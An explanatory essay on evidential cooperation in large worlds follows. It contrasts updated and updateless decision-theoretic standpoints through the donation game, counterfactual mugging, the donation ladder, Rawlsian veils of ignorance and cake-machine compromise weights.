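# Updateless and updated standpoints in evidential cooperation

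## Cooperation with distant agents and the two standpoints

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents who reason alike but want different things can all gain by serving one another's values, even if they live too far apart ever to interact. An agent's decision to help is evidence that distant agents who reason the same way will help too. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, set it out at length under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), which older texts still use. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses the newer name and builds a game-theoretic model. The literature is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that hosted part of the work, lists this literature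 in its *Overview* but does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

An agent that accepts the idea of cooperating with distant agents still has to choose between two standpoints for judging it, which sometimes lead to different decisions. From the updated standpoint, the agent asks whether cooperating is worthwhile given everything it now knows, including its own values and circumstances. An agent taking the updateless standpoint instead behaves in whatever way would have looked best before it knew those things.

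### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game he adapted from a June 1983 column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (in Hofstadter 1985). An organiser sends twenty people the same letter and asks each to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), without talking to the others. A player who replies C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while one who replies D adds $5 to her own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. The organiser ends the letter by telling the players they were chosen because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

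Suppose that *k* of the other nineteen reply C. Then a player gets 2*k* dollars if she replies C and 2*k* + 5 if she replies D. D is $5 better whatever *k* is. Yet if all twenty follow that argument, each goes home with $5, and if all twenty cooperate, each goes home with $38. (The best result for one player is to defect alone, for $43, and the worst is to cooperate alone, for nothing.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose based on what its action causes. One player's letter has no effect on anyone else's, so a causal reasoner treats *k* as a fixed fact about the world and defects for the $5, whether or not she knows *k*.

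Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent calculates its expected payoff conditional on each action and chooses the action with the highest. If the players all think alike, a player who finds herself replying C should expect more C's from the others than if she finds herself replying D. Her evidential influence on another player is how much more likely that player is to cooperate given that she cooperates than given that she does not. If this influence is the same for all nineteen other players, cooperating raises the amount she expects to receive from them by $38 times the influence, but she gives up $5. She should therefore cooperate if the influence exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. If the others are exact copies of her, the influence is 100 points, so she gets $38 if she cooperates and $5 if she does not.

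Most of the intuition for cooperating comes from the case of exact copies. Two deterministic copies in the same situation cannot reply differently, so neither can get the tempting outcome of defecting while the other cooperates. Small differences hardly change this. A player whose letter is in Arial has little reason to think that a player whose letter is in Times New Roman will reach a different conclusion. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality and denied that it involved anything occult. A schoolchild does not choose the answer to 507 divided by 13, and in the same way, reasoning that leads one player to cooperate leads similar reasoners to cooperate too.

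Many philosophers remain unconvinced, and their standard objection is that evidential reasoning goes wrong in other cases. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Oesterheld discusses, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, because a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit. Chewing gum actually protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among carriers of the gene and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. Someone who treats chewing as evidence that she has the gene will refuse the gum and so increase her risk of dying.

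Oesterheld gives two replies. The first is that a gene influences the decision from outside the reasoning in the gum case, whereas the players in the donation game choose alike because they go through the same reasoning, and several decision theories treat these links differently. The second is that an evidential reasoner may get the gum case right anyway. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, so a choice based on reading the study and working through the calculation reveals little about who carries it. The second reply also limits the argument for cooperation. If a player cooperates for superrational reasons, her choice is evidence only about people who accept such reasons, so the argument for C fails when her nineteen opponents find superrationality laughable.

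### From twenty players to a large universe

The argument seldom matters on Earth, because people are not near-copies of one another and usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice provides. Oesterheld says that if he received a real letter of this kind, he would not be convinced that his reply almost determined the others' replies.

If space is infinite, or if there are many universes, then a vast number of civilisations probably exist beyond any possible contact, and some of their members think about problems like this one much as some people here do. With so many agents, one's choice can be evidence of many more cooperators even if it is only weak evidence about each agent. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of distant agents reason so differently that one's choice is no evidence about them, and that one's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others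 cooperates by only one percentage point. If those others number a billion, the expected number of cooperators still rises by ten million.

This kind of cooperation also depends on the agents having different values. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world with little of it left. She can reduce it a bit further, which she values at 1 unit, or she can give 100 units to distant agents who also care about other things, for example by founding a happy society with art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting things lives in a world full of them, but also full of misery that she could easily relieve. Neither agent can affect the other. But if they reason alike, and each takes the other's willingness to help to be correlated with her own, both do better by helping.

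In the symmetrical case, *n* agents all make the same choice. Each can produce an amount *b* for her own values, or an amount *h* for the values of each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. If everyone helps, each of the *n* agents picks any given agent with probability *k*/*n*, so every agent can expect *kh* for her own values. Helping is therefore better exactly when *kh* is greater than *b*. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the group, and it gives an agent's own values no priority. With *k* = 1, an agent should help a stranger's values whenever she can do so more efficiently than she can help her own. Oesterheld offers this as an illustration and admits that the symmetry is unrealistic.

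Real agents would have different options and resources, and none of their options would be labelled as cooperation. Oesterheld proposes that they use a compromise utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent wants them. The compromise is a weighted sum of such functions, one for each partner (an agent whose values one has an evidential reason to serve), and every partner maximises that same sum in her own part of the universe. Treutlein proves that the partners must share one set of weights to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve for herself without making someone else worse off. If they maximise different sums, they could still benefit from exchanging favours. Choosing the weights is harder, and the answer can depend on the standpoint.

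All this presupposes that an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of agents with *other* values. If her choice correlates only with those of near-copies who share her values, she has nobody to trade with. Oesterheld doubts that the correlations are so limited, because the same decision theory is compatible with all kinds of goals. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more pessimistic and sketches a model in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. Nobody has measured such correlations, and it is hard to see how anyone could, so ECL rests on a judgement about how minds in general reason.

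### Before and after the coin falls

The standard illustration of the two standpoints is a single-agent thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega now asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over the $100 on tails. Nesov rules out two other reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so the agent has no reputation to build, and she may assume that the coin fell the same way in practically every branch of reality, so no other version of her is collecting the prize.

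Before the toss, a rule of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a rule of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who heard of the game in time would gladly precommit, that is, bind herself now to a later action that she might then no longer want to take. She could, for instance, sign a contract that fines her $1,000 if she refuses. In Nesov's story she hears of the game too late for that. The coin has landed, and paying costs her $100 with nothing to come back.

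An agent judging from the *updated standpoint* values each option by its expected result given everything she now knows. Knowing that the coin fell tails, she compares losing $100 with losing nothing and keeps her money. An agent judging from the *updateless standpoint* values policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation she might be in, by their expected results before she learned some piece of information. She then does what the best policy prescribes, which here is to pay. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) makes the same distinction between two forms of evidential decision theory: one picks the best action on updated probabilities, and the other follows the policy that is best "with respect to some prior". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. This definition leaves the choice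 of prior open, so an agent could go back to before the coin toss, before she knew her own values, or further still.

An updateless agent responds to information, although the name leads people to picture one that ignores what it sees. It does so through a policy that covers the various things it might find out. Oesterheld gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. Anyone would throw it away, and anyone who had to fix a rule before the first bite would choose to throw it away if it tasted foul. The two standpoints agree here, as they do in nearly all of ordinary life. Counterfactual mugging is unusual because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. A policy of paying earns its reward on heads but requires the payment on tails, and an agent who sees tails knows that it can no longer get the reward.

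Oesterheld and DiGiovanni disagree about what she should then do. Oesterheld favours paying, arguing that a careful reasoner would have committed in advance to acting this way in general. DiGiovanni agrees that she should commit if she gets the chance, but holds that an agent who is "born into" the problem after the coin has landed has no reason to deliberate as if it had not. The post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), whose title abbreviates updateless decision theory, acknowledges at the outset that, roughly speaking, acting updatelessly means doing something one currently judges to be bad. Anyone who defends acting this way has to explain why that is acceptable.

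### A separate question from causal versus evidential

People who like evidential reasoning often like updatelessness too, so the two debates are easy to confuse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates them by examining what each combination of views implies in three test cases.

The first is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. The second is a version in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1 million if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. The third is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same decision procedure, which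 is in effect a two-player donation game.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updated | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updated | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |

With transparent boxes, even an evidential reasoner takes both if she judges from the updated standpoint. She can already see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. But such an agent rarely sees the million. MacDermott and colleagues put her average winnings at $11,000, compared with $990,010 for an agent who would leave the $1,000 behind.

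The last column matters most for ECL. In it, evidential reasoners cooperate and causal reasoners defect from either standpoint. The standpoint makes no difference because the twins learn nothing before they choose, so they have no knowledge to set aside. Updatelessness alone therefore does not produce cooperation in the donation game. Cooperation comes from evidential reasoning or a relative of it, such as functional decision theory, on which one chooses for every instance of one's decision procedure at once.

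Nor does precommitment bring a causal reasoner into the large-world version. Oesterheld imagines her learning that tonight someone will copy her atom by atom, and that tomorrow she will play the donation game against the copies. She would do well to bind herself today, because her resolve today will cause the copies to cooperate. Distant civilisations are not copies of her future self, though, and binding herself causes nothing there. (Oesterheld allows a weaker form of cooperation if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since future branches do descend from her.)

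The standpoint starts to matter when agents learn something before they act. In a large universe they always do, because each agent knows its own values and something about its situation by the time it asks whether to cooperate.

### When the compromise favours the other side

Oesterheld gives an example in which such knowledge turns an agent against a compromise that it had good reason to accept. Two agents will each receive a pair of buttons for a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, and each cares only about the cake it gets itself. One button sends a portion to the agent who presses it, and the other sends a 20 per cent larger portion to the other agent. Each agent may press only one button. The machine makes a single flavour, and nobody knows which until the buttons arrive. The two agents cannot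 communicate, but their reasoning about compromises is perfectly correlated.

The day before, the two agents' positions mirror each other, and the natural compromise is to maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities. All the cake, 2.2 portions in total, then goes to whichever agent prefers the flavour. If a portion is worth 2 units to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 unit to the other, and both flavours are equally likely, the compromise has an expected value of 2.2 units for each agent, compared with 1.5 if each served itself.

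Then the buttons arrive, and the machine makes vanilla. Under the compromise, the strawberry lover gives its portion away and gets nothing, when it could have had 1 unit by serving itself. Its correlation with the other agent doesn't help, because the vanilla lover's part in the compromise is to keep its own cake. In a large enough universe, there is also a vanilla lover whose machine makes strawberry. Each has learned that the compromise favours the other, and each now loses by keeping to a compromise it would have chosen the day before. Should they still press the button that sends the cake away?

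## How ignorance of one's position and of others' choices sustains cooperation

The strawberry lover would have welcomed the compromise the day before, but once it knows the flavour, it has a reason to abandon the compromise. Oesterheld thinks cooperation based on evidential influence is generally vulnerable to information in this way. He refines Paul Almond's remark that "lack of knowledge is power" to "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An agent can lose that power by learning what the others will do or where it stands among them.

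### The postal worker's forecast

In a variant of the donation game called the Devious postal worker, the twenty players live in the same area and reply by post. A player who has read Hofstadter writes a C, for "cooperate", on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker recognises the address and tells her that the staff have been betting on the replies for years and can now predict them almost perfectly, even those of first-time players. Lately the staff have also been telling each player what they expect the others to do, and after some adjustment their predictions are nearly flawless again. The worker says that this time 18 of her 19 fellow players will defect and one will cooperate, then gives her back the card and a pen so that she can change her answer.

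Before this conversation, she had a reason to reply C because more of the others would probably cooperate if she did. Now she expects one other cooperator whatever she writes, so she gets $2 if she writes C and $7 if she writes D. In the original game, cooperating was worthwhile if her influence on each of the others exceeded about 13 percentage points, but a near-perfect forecast leaves that influence close to zero.

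The effect would have been the same if the worker had told her that all 19 others would cooperate, since she would then get $38 for C and $43 for D. The argument for cooperating needs the others' choices to vary with hers, so it fails whenever she is sure of them, whether they cooperate or defect. Each player gains $5 by defecting, given what she has been told. But every player hears a forecast and can make the same calculation, so most of them defect and they all end up worse off. The nineteen defectors get $7 each and the lone cooperator gets nothing, whereas twenty players who had heard no forecast could have had $38 each.

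Some knowledge of the other players helps cooperation. The players learn from the organiser's letter that they think alike, and without that knowledge they would have no reason to cooperate. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post about common objections to ECL, finds it puzzling that learning a lot about one's partner seems good for ordinary acausal trade, in which agents who cannot interact bargain by modelling one another, but bad for ECL. The commenter suspects that the difference lies in what one learns. The postal worker's case supports this, because learning how another agent reasons can raise one's evidential influence on it, but that influence disappears once one learns what the agent will decide.

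### Paying not to know

An evidential reasoner who sees such a conversation coming has a reason to avoid it, even at a price. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box unless the agent pays them $1. She knows that once she has seen the contents she will take both boxes, whatever they are. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this, so she expects to be shown an empty box. She therefore pays, because if she stays ignorant she will take only the closed box and will probably find $1 million in it.

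This looks like burying one's head in the sand, and the philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about the theory, but they think another case shows the fault better. In Newcomb's problem the dollar at least stops the agent's later self from making a choice that she now thinks is bad. Their own example is a prisoner whose captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. A light in his cell usually flashes red if they will and green if they won't. After a red flash he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too, and his captors erase his memory between the two flashes. If he is the kind of person who pays, a red light tells him less, so he is less confident that he will be tortured. But the coin has already landed, and his dollar has changed nothing except his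 beliefs. (Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation depends on disputed rules for reasoning about which of several similar moments one is in.)

Unlike this prisoner, players who avoid the postal worker choose differently from players who have heard the forecast, and they end up richer.

An updateless player doesn't need to avoid the post office. She asks which rule for replying would have looked best before she went there, and if she expected the others to think as she does, the rule is to cooperate whatever the worker tells her. In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the post's author distinguishes updatelessness in this sense from fear of learning information. If all twenty players follow the rule, a forecast of mass defection can't come true, so a good forecaster won't make it. In this respect the case is more favorable than counterfactual mugging, where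 tails comes up half the time however good the agent's policy is. But an updateless player among ordinary ones will hear the bad forecast, cooperate anyway, and get $2 when she could have had $7 by defecting.

### The donation ladder

In Oesterheld's Donation ladder, Omega writes to everyone on a long list. A player who replies C gives $5 to the next player down, and one who replies D gives herself $2. Player 1 can't receive $5 from anyone, and the last player's C benefits no one. The players reason alike and care only about their own money. They hear nothing about one another's choices, and in the basic version they don't know their own positions on the list either, though they may learn them in other versions.

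Suppose there are 100 of them. If all cooperate, player 1 gets nothing and the other 99 get $5 each, an average of $4.95. If all defect, each gets $2. A player who doesn't know her place has a 99 per cent chance of having a predecessor. If that predecessor is certain to choose as she does, she can expect 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 from replying C and $2 from replying D. With weaker correlation she should cooperate as long as

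0.99 × $5 × (her influence on her predecessor) > $2,

which requires an influence of just over 40 percentage points. The ladder demands more than the donation game because only one other player can benefit her, not nineteen.

Players on the ladder cannot causally affect anyone above them, so they could not build up cooperation by rewarding one another even if they played many times. Oesterheld contrasts this with a donation circle, in which each of six players can give $5 to the next player around the circle. Over many rounds, a player's generosity could come back to her if all the others passed it on. On the ladder, her only reason to be generous is her evidential influence on the player above.

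Now suppose that Omega prints each player's number on her letter. Player 1 sees that nobody can help her, so she defects and gets $2 instead of nothing. Player 2 works out that player 1 won't help him whatever he does, so he defects as well. Player 3 predicts this and defects too, and so on up to player 100. They all end up with $2. Compared with universal cooperation, player 1 has gained $2 and each of the other 99 has lost $3.

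Numbering the players undermines cooperation because one of them is first. If Omega numbered the six players in the circle, each would still have a predecessor in the same situation as her own, so the argument for defecting could not start from a player without a predecessor.

An updateless player who knows her number asks which policy would have looked best before Omega handed the numbers out, and that policy can depend on the numbers. Under the best one, players 1 to 99 cooperate and player 100, whose C would help nobody, takes the $2. This yields an average of $4.97, two cents more than players who don't know their numbers can get. But player 1 gets $0. She is like the agent who sees tails in counterfactual mugging, since she has learned that she is the one who pays. Oesterheld concedes that once she knows her number, she still "wins" by defecting unless she is already updateless or has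 precommitted.

Players who settle on a policy in advance can even benefit greatly from learning their positions. In another of Oesterheld's games, twenty players do best if exactly five of them reply to a letter. If each replies with a probability of one quarter, exactly five reply about 20 per cent of the time. If the letters are numbered on the back, and all the players decide before looking that numbers 1 to 5 will reply, exactly five reply every time. Exact copies could rely on one another to pick the same five numbers, while less similar players would have to look for an obvious choice.

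### Must player 42 reason back to player 1?

Oesterheld doubts that every player on a numbered ladder has to follow the chain of defection. Player 42 defects only because he thinks about what the 41 players before him will decide. If he instead assumes that player 41, who is in almost the same situation, will probably do whatever he does, he cooperates, and players with similar numbers probably do too. Player 1 may be unable to avoid noticing that she has no predecessor, and player 2 may also be unable to avoid noticing this about her. Players with two-digit numbers may be able to avoid thinking about what their predecessors will decide. Oesterheld adds that many decision theories would recommend not thinking about what the others will do, just as they would recommend staying ignorant of one's position.

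Somebody has to be the first to cooperate, and that player has a reason to defect. Suppose that players 1 to 9 defect and the rest cooperate. Player 10 then gives up $2 and receives nothing. If she knows that she is the first cooperator, she has the same reason to defect as player 1 had, and if she defects, player 11 is in the same position. The players now know their own positions, so cooperation among the higher numbers can last only if they are too uncertain about one another's reasoning to tell where it begins. Player 42, for example, might be unsure whether the changeover comes at 5, 15 or 50. He should cooperate if he still thinks player 41 is at least 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate if player 42 does.

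Such ignorance is plausible among people. Oesterheld compares the chain to the standard argument about a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Many theorists find this conclusion unsatisfactory, and people in experiments do cooperate in games of fixed length (Gallice and Monzón 2018, *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*). So player 42 need not defect, but his reason to cooperate depends on doubts about how far the other players think things through, and a group of better reasoners would have fewer such doubts.

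### Why ignorance alone is not enough

A causal reasoner defects on the ladder even if she doesn't know her position. At every position, choosing C costs her $2, sends $5 to somebody else, and has no effect on her predecessor. The table shows what players do if they reason very similarly and follow the chain of defection to its end.

| | Place unknown | Place known |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, from either standpoint | defect | defect |
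| Evidential, updated | cooperate | defect |
| Evidential, updateless | cooperate | cooperate, except player 100 |

Not knowing their place in the order can make causal reasoners cooperate in a different game, where later players see what earlier ones did. In Gallice and Monzón's model, self-interested players decide in turn whether to put one unit into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by some factor and divides it equally among all the players. Nobody knows her place in the order, but each sees what one or more of her immediate predecessors did. If everyone's strategy is to contribute unless she sees a defection, a player keeps the contributions going by contributing and can end them by defecting.

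With ten players and a factor of 2.5, everyone gets 1.5 units if all contribute. A player who knew that she was last would defect, because her share of the nine earlier contributions would be worth 2.25 and she would have no successors to discourage. If players knew their positions, the player before her would then have no reason to contribute either, and so on back to the first. A player who sees only that her immediate predecessor contributed could be anywhere from second to tenth. On average she expects five contributions before hers, so defecting would earn her only 1.25, and she contributes. If each player sees one predecessor, full contribution is possible whenever the factor is at least 2, and below that nobody contributes. Full contribution can survive hints about a player's place, but it then requires a higher factor.

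These players contribute to influence successors who may observe them. The ladder's players have no such successors, and the one player whose choice matters to them comes before them. People also cooperate less than the model implies. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports an experiment in which most subjects free-rode and only about 30 per cent behaved as Gallice and Monzón's theory predicts. The result concerns causal incentives, so we can infer little from it about how people would respond to evidential ones.

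### The veils of Harsanyi and Rawls

Moral philosophers have long used ignorance of one's position for a different purpose, to make judgements impartial. A *veil of ignorance* is a real or imagined state in which a chooser does not know which person, position or values will be its own. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known versions, which hide different things from the chooser. The encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* describes an impartial observer who supposes that she is equally likely to be any member of society, with that person's tastes and situation. Rawls imagines parties who must agree on principles of justice for their society while knowing very little about it or about themselves.

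| Chooser | Does not know | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's observer | which person she will be | everyone's desires, interests and circumstances |
| Rawls's parties | their class, race, gender, talents and values, or their society's history and wealth | general facts from the sciences, and that everyone needs certain goods such as rights and income |
| Player on the unnumbered ladder | her place on the list | the payoffs, her own aims, and that the others reason as she does |
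| Donation-game player who has heard no forecast | what the others will reply | the payoffs, her own aims, and that the others reason as she does |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Harsanyi's veil "thin" and Rawls's "thick". It explains that Rawls wanted to hide so much because people's desires are partly products of the institutions they live under. If the parties knew that many citizens of a segregated society had racist preferences, and gave every preference equal weight, they could approve laws that serve those preferences. The ladder's veil is thin, since each player knows that she wants money. ECL would need a thicker veil if agents had to set aside their own values, which may be harder than forgetting a number on a list.

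On the ladder, Harsanyi's observer would make the same calculation as an ignorant evidential player. With an equal chance of being any of the 100, she prefers an expected $4.95 from universal cooperation to $2 from universal defection. But she doesn't need evidential reasoning to use this calculation, because she is ranking outcomes for the whole group. A player on the ladder chooses only her own reply, so the group's average is relevant to her only if her reply is evidence about the others'.

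Rawls argued that his parties, in their special circumstances, should instead judge the basic structure of their society by Maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible result. Applied to the ladder, Maximin favours defection, because cooperation leaves player 1 with nothing while defection gives everyone $2. Rawls noticed a similar problem when he asked how much each generation should save for the next. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) report in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that he declined to use Maximin there. The first generation is the worst off and later saving can't help it, so the rule would require nobody to save.

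### Saving for the next generation

Saving across generations has the same structure as the ladder. Each generation can benefit the one after it, none can repay the one before, and nobody has saved for the first. Rawls supposed that the parties all belong to one generation but don't know which. If each cares only about her own standard of living, this ignorance gives her no reason to save. Rawls observed that earlier generations either saved or did not, and "there is nothing the parties can do to affect it". Such parties are like causal reasoners on the unnumbered ladder.

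The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Rawls first suggested thinking of the parties as heads of families who want their nearest descendants to do well. Later, following the philosopher Jane English, he required them to choose the principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. Gustafsson and Mogensen find this requirement ad hoc. It also has an absurd consequence, since someone who is glad to be alive might want her ancestors to have followed whatever peculiar pattern of saving led to her birth, but her wanting this would not make the pattern just.

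They propose that the parties instead follow evidential decision theory and choose by the news value of their decision. On this view, agreeing to a principle gives the parties evidence about which principles govern their society, but does not cause society to adopt it. Contractualists of this kind already assume full compliance, meaning that everyone past, present and future follows whatever principles the parties choose. So if the parties choose a principle that requires saving, they learn that earlier generations saved for them, which gives even purely self-interested parties a reason to choose some saving. The peculiar pattern that led to their births no longer matters, because they already know that they exist and their choice can't give them any further evidence about that.

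The proposal also addresses one way the parties might discover their place. Suppose that the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and create a much richer second generation. If the parties think their choice causes the outcome, they can reason that the second generation's existence depends on that choice while their own does not. They must therefore be the first generation, so they choose to save nothing. Parties who treat the choice only as evidence can't draw this conclusion in advance. If they choose saving, they may turn out to be in the second generation, and they would be glad to learn it.

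Even evidential parties need a rule for spreading their probabilities over the places they might occupy. Gustafsson and Mogensen illustrate this with a case in which the first generation has a well-being of 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, it has only 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation will exist, with a well-being of 13. What saving is worth to the parties depends on how they count:

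- Parties who think they are equally likely to belong to either generation, given that they exist, value saving at (1 + 13)/2 = 7.
- Parties who give equal probability to the three possible positions (first generation with a successor, first generation without one, second generation) value it at (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5.
- Parties who give each result of the chance event its probability of one half, and then divide that equally among the generations that would exist, value it at ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4.

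Depending on the method used, saving is better than not saving, equally good, or worse. Gustafsson and Mogensen defend the figure of 4, which comes from maximising expected average well-being. Over a series of choices, the other two methods can lead the parties to a plan that leaves everyone worse off however chance turns out.

Their argument assumes full compliance, which makes the choices of different generations perfectly correlated, whereas in ECL one has to argue that distant agents' choices are correlated at all. It is also about what justice requires. A real member of the first generation would know that nobody had saved for her. She might accept that justice requires her to save and still, like player 1, have no self-interested reason to do so from the updated standpoint.

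### The strongest civilisation

Oesterheld extends the ladder to a tree. A player who cooperates gives $2 each to at least three players further down the list, and one who defects keeps $5. He then applies the idea to hierarchies of power, in which the strong can help or harm the weak but the weak can do nothing in return. In "Intergalactic relations", many civilisations have followed similar evolutionary paths but started at different times, so some are far more advanced than others. Most conceal themselves to some extent, and nobody knows which is the most powerful. One civilisation finds another that can't yet harness the energy of its own star and still suffers from diseases that the more advanced civilisation could cure in an instant. The leader's advisers recommend destroying the weaker civilisation and taking its resources.

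The leader of a civilisation that could plunder a weaker one has an evidential reason not to. The leader's own civilisation may be just as weak compared with one it has yet to meet, and restraint is evidence that stronger civilisations which reason alike will spare it too. Knowing that it is the stronger of the two doesn't remove this reason, though it may weaken it by suggesting that the civilisation ranks higher overall. Restraint is worthwhile as long as the expected value of protection from stronger civilisations exceeds the value of the plunder. A causal reasoner, by contrast, might well choose to plunder, since the weaker civilisation can't retaliate.

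Concealment helps preserve a civilisation's evidential reason to spare others. If it hides, others that reason like it will probably hide too, and none of them can be sure that it is the strongest. If they all advertised their strength, the strongest would learn that it had nobody to fear. From the updated standpoint, it would then have no evidential reason to spare anyone. The second strongest could work this out and would no longer expect its own restraint to protect it from the strongest, so the chain of defection could start again from the top. An updateless civilisation would still hold back even if it knew that it was the strongest, provided that restraint looked best before it learned its rank. It would get nothing in return, just as player 1 gets nothing for giving up her $2.

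## How the standpoint changes the terms of the compromise

A player on the ladder either cooperates or defects, but agents who compromise usually also have to settle how much each side gets, which depends on the weights in their compromise utility function. Oesterheld's cake machine example shows that two agents may be willing to compromise from either standpoint but choose different weights depending on which standpoint they take.

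### The cake machine on the second day

On day one, before the two agents knew the flavour, the natural compromise gave their utilities equal weight. Oesterheld suggests that if they chose their weights only on day two, when they know that the machine makes vanilla, it might be more natural to count the strawberry lover's utility double. A portion of vanilla then adds 2 to the weighted sum whoever eats it, so each agent presses the button that sends the larger amount to the other. Each gets 1.2 portions instead of the one it could have given itself.

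Oesterheld specifies the weights without working out what each agent receives, but the amounts follow from his setup:

| | Strawberry lover, if vanilla | Vanilla lover, if vanilla | Each agent's average over both flavours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Day-one weights kept | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The reset weights give both agents more than they would get alone, whichever flavour comes up, but less on average than the day-one weights do. So the updateless compromise has the highest expected value in advance, but it can require an agent to accept a net loss, whereas an updated agent never accepts terms that it expects to leave it worse off.

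The agents don't have to agree on the exact figure of 2. If the vanilla lover's utility has a weight of 1, any weight between about 1.67 and 2.4 for the strawberry lover leads to the swap. Below that range the vanilla lover gets all the cake, and above it the strawberry lover does.

Resetting the weights is wasteful because it makes the agents send cake to whoever likes the flavour less. When the machine makes vanilla, the vanilla lover gives up a portion it values at 2 units so that the strawberry lover can have 1.2. When it makes strawberry, the strawberry lover does the same. If both stopped, each would lose 1.2 units on the flavour it likes less and gain 2 on the one it prefers. More generally, agents who keep the same positive weights in every situation maximise the expected value of a single weighted sum. No other plan can be better in advance for both, because its expected sum would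 have to exceed that maximum.

A similar loss can occur within one person. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone who finds two moral theories equally plausible and is about to hear an argument that will favour one of them. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 according to the favoured theory and 1 according to its rival, and a safe option, worth 4 according to both. If she always follows the theory she finds more plausible, she will take the bold option whatever she hears. Suppose the argument raises her confidence in one theory to 60 per cent. According to either theory, her plan then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always taking the safe option would give her 4. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other rules that avoid comparing values across theories.

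### The hungrier brother

Gloor gives a more everyday example in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. He and his brother have to divide a pizza, and ordinarily the fair division is half each. But suppose he likes pizza much more than his brother does and is much hungrier, and that chance determined which of them would be the hungry one. Before they knew, it would have been rational to agree that the hungrier brother would get the larger share, because he gains more from the extra slices than the other loses. From the updateless standpoint, the less hungry brother should stick to that agreement even though they never made it.

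Gloor doubts that people should apply this reasoning to ECL, but the example shows what it would require. Two updated brothers might look for a division that benefits both about equally. Updateless brothers would give the pizza to whoever benefits more from it, and the less hungry one would accept his smaller share because the same arrangement could have favoured him.

Unlike the cake machine, this example also requires comparing levels of enjoyment. If chance decides only who is hungry tonight, each brother can compare his own enjoyment when hungry with his own enjoyment when full. If chance also decides who was born with a taste for pizza, they have to compare one person's enjoyment with another's.

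### Equal expected gains

Oesterheld wants weights that don't favour anyone, because an agent that adopts a biased compromise should expect others to bias theirs too. Biased weights also make agents miss mutual gains. Suppose each of two agents can take some amount for itself or give the other slightly more. Both do better if they always give, but if each puts extra weight on its own values, each will take the smaller amount for itself when the difference is small enough.

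His proposal is that the compromise should give every agent the same expected gain. In the simplest version, agent *i*'s gain is

E[*uᵢ* | everyone adopts the compromise] − E[*uᵢ* | no compromise],

where *uᵢ* is the agent's utility and E is its expected value. Both terms depend on what the agents know, so the weights that equalise the gains depend on it too. On day one, equal weights give each cake lover an expected gain of 0.7 units. Once they know that the machine makes vanilla, the same weights give the strawberry lover a loss of 1 and the vanilla lover a gain of 2.4. The reset weights bring gains of 0.2 and 0.4, which are equal if the strawberry lover's units count double.

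That last condition shows the rule still needs a way to compare the agents' units. Oesterheld thinks a mistake matters less here than it would if the agents added up their utilities. A poor choice of units may divide the gains unevenly, but everyone still gains something.

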